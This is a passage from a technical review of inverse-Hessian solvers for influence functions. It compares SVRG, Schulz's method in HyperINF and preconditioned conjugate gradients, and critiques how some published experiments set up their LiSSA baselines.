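The pseudocode in Fisher and colleagues computes Hᵢuₜ₋₁ and Hᵢũ separately, but an HVP is linear in its vector, so the single product Hᵢ(uₜ₋₁ − ũ) is enough. Their SVRG version also returns H⁻¹v, while their versions for CG and stochastic gradient descent return −H⁻¹v, so switching solvers without correcting the sign would reverse every ranking.

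SVRG could also be combined with preconditioning, though neither Wang and colleagues nor Fisher and colleagues tried this. In the illustration with a random flat curvature, a perfect preconditioner and η = 0.1, each epoch of about 45 single-example steps would reduce the typical error in the flat entry roughly ninefold.

Fisher and colleagues list how many single-example HVPs each solver needs to bring the expected squared error below ε. Here κ is the largest possible curvature of a single example divided by the smallest eigenvalue of H, Δ is the squared length of the solution, and σ² measures the sampling noise. Errors and lengths are in the norm that matches q. The last two columns ignore constant factors and assume n = 55,000 and Δ/ε = 10,000, which is a 1% error in length:

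| Solver | HVPs needed | κ = 500 | κ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | n√κ · log(Δ/ε) | 11 million | 510 million |
| Stochastic gradient descent | σ²/ε + κ log(κΔ/ε) | 7,700 + σ²/ε | 23 million + σ²/ε |
| SVRG | (n + κ) log(κΔ/ε) | 0.86 million | 24 million |
| Accelerated SVRG | (n + √(nκ)) log(κΔ/ε) | 0.93 million | 6.7 million |

SVRG needs far fewer products than CG because the number it needs scales with n + κ, while CG's scales with n√κ. Accelerated SVRG, which adds a form of momentum, helps only when κ is larger than n. For stochastic gradient descent, the σ²/ε term dominates at high accuracy. Making the error vector ten times shorter multiplies this term by 100 but adds only a few epochs to an SVRG run.

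However, SVRG still needs a full pass over the data for every ũ, so, like exact CG, it is ruled out for language-model pretraining data. Computing Hũ on a fixed subsample would avoid the full pass, but every Hᵢ would then have to come from the same subsample, and the solution would have the same bias as subsampled CG.

Fisher and colleagues argue that variance reduction has little benefit even where it is practical. They treat the training set as a random sample from a population and ask how far the computed influence is from the population influence. With n training examples, the squared error is of order 1/n even if the solver is exact, so reaching a squared error of ε requires n to grow as 1/ε. SVRG's computation is proportional to n, so it also grows as 1/ε, as it does for stochastic gradient descent. SVRG is faster only if the sampling noise is large.

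The argument is sound for estimating a population quantity, but attribution usually concerns a particular model and its training data. The Hessian of the loss on that data is then the correct matrix and has no sampling error, so a solver that converges faster is useful. The theory also assumes a convex loss.

Fisher and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BART-base on question answering and DistilGPT-2 on text continuation, using training subsets of different sizes. They treated the largest subset, 5,000 examples for BART and 2,000 for DistilGPT-2, as the population. They computed its influence values with 100 epochs of SVRG and used 50 passes over the data for the estimates from smaller subsets. Because the Hessians had negative curvature, Fisher and colleagues added just enough damping to keep q from falling without limit during a run.

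Stochastic gradient descent and SVRG gave about the same error, and CG matched them when it had enough computation. Stochastic gradient descent gave a reasonable estimate on large datasets before completing one pass. For question answering, the error fell about tenfold as the subset grew from 40 to 300 examples, but for text continuation it hardly changed with subset size and was very noisy. Arnoldi iteration did best on question answering with 200 examples or fewer.

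These results support the theory about total error but provide little evidence about which solver is most accurate. Every estimate was compared with influence computed on a much larger dataset, so the error from having too little data could have hidden any differences between solvers.

### Doubling the series at every step

Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, used a faster iteration that computes the whole inverse matrix instead of one iHVP. It is called Schulz's method, and with A for the damped matrix, each step is

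Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ(2I − AXₜ)

Multiplying out the update shows that each step squares the remaining error Eₜ = I − AXₜ, so Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ². With X₀ = ηI, Xₜ is the sum of the first 2ᵗ terms of the Neumann series. In the running example with η = 0.09, 12 steps sum 4,096 terms and bring the flat entry well within 1%, while LiSSA needs 2,560 steps to reach 1%.

The drawback is that Schulz's method multiplies full matrices. HyperINF therefore makes the matrix much smaller, mainly for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices alongside them. For a trained matrix with d rows and r columns, the ordinary curvature block is rd × rd. HyperINF replaces it with a d × d matrix by assuming that the columns of the gradient are independent, have zero mean and share the same distribution. With r = 16, the smaller matrix takes 0.39% of the memory of the ordinary block.

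Zhou and colleagues tested Schulz's method and LiSSA on inverting artificial matrices of the form (1/N)Σssᵀ + 0.01I, where each s is a random Gaussian vector. The dimension d ranged from 512 to 4,096 and the number of vectors N from 200 to 12,800. Schulz's method converged in every case, while LiSSA's error grew exponentially in most cases and reached about 100,000 in some small ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LiSSA may be sensitive to its starting point.

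The missing step size in their LiSSA recursion is a better explanation, because without one the recursion diverges whenever an eigenvalue is above 2. The largest eigenvalue of such a random matrix is close to (1 + √(d/N))² + 0.01, which is below 2 only if N is at least about six times d. With d = 512 and N = 200, it is about 6.8, so LiSSA must diverge from almost any starting point. With N = 12,800, it is about 1.45, so LiSSA should converge, which agrees with their observation that it worked only when N was large.

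With η = 0.1, LiSSA would also have converged for d = 512 and N = 200, but only after about 4,600 steps. Schulz's method started from X₀ = 0.0005I, which is small enough for every matrix in the test. Its roughly 20 steps sum about a million terms of the series. The test therefore confirms that Schulz's method is fast, but it does not show that a correctly scaled LiSSA is unstable.

HyperINF also did well in applications. Zhou and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in six language tasks, fine-tuned the model RoBERTa-large on each, and inspected the 20% of examples with the most suspicious scores. On average, HyperINF found 58% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for gradient dot products and 36% for LiSSA. If LiSSA was again run without a scale, it was a weak baseline. HyperINF used a different curvature matrix, so we can't attribute its lead to Schulz's method alone. A d × d matrix of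 this size is usually small enough to invert directly.

### Preconditioned conjugate gradients and later work

CG can also use a preconditioner, building its search directions from (P + λI)⁻¹r instead of the residual r. The κ in the error bound is then the condition number of the preconditioned system. With the three curvature estimates from the start of this section, preconditioned CG gives a flat entry of 49.6 after one step, while ordinary CG reaches only 2.3 after two. Both versions of CG require full passes or a fixed subsample, whereas ASTRA can use fresh batches.

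There seem to be no published attribution results with preconditioned CG, and the recent examples come from neighbouring fields. *Trust Your Targets* (2026) added preconditioners to CG in a method for training networks, to reduce the number of iterations needed. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) suggests inverting small diagonal blocks of the matrix, or using a random low-rank approximation of it, as alternatives to K-FAC.

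*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) compared truncated Neumann series, CG and K-FAC on linear regression, where the exact inverse is available. With a fixed number of iterations, the two iterative solvers quickly lost accuracy as the number of parameters grew and the Hessian became ill-conditioned. K-FAC is exact for this problem, so the test shows how poor conditioning affects iterative solvers, but not how K-FAC's errors would compare with theirs on a real network.

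*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) instead changes the system that CG solves. The method applies to networks that stay close to a linear approximation throughout training. In these networks, removing data moves the parameters only along combinations of the training examples' output gradients, so CG only has to solve for the coefficients of those combinations. The system has one unknown for each output on each training example, regardless of the number of model parameters.

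This is practical for small datasets. With 1,000 examples and ten outputs, the matrix has 100 million entries, but for the 55,000 MNIST images it would have about 300 billion. The change can also make the system harder for CG to solve. If the loss has the same curvature in every output, each eigenvalue of the new matrix is the old damped eigenvalue times a number proportional to the undamped curvature. In the running example, this would raise the condition number from 500 to about 500,000, so CG would need a preconditioner here too.

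The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes ASTRA as a more accurate refinement of EK-FAC that needs less tuning. Two applied studies from the same autumn still use EK-FAC alone. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) computes influence on fine-tuned language models with Kronfluence, the public EK-FAC package that Wang and colleagues also used, and keeps most of its default settings. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) applies EK-FAC layer by layer to vision-language models. Both studies had already fitted EK-FAC, so running a few hundred ASTRA steps on a handful of queries could have shown whether a more accurate solve would change their rankings.
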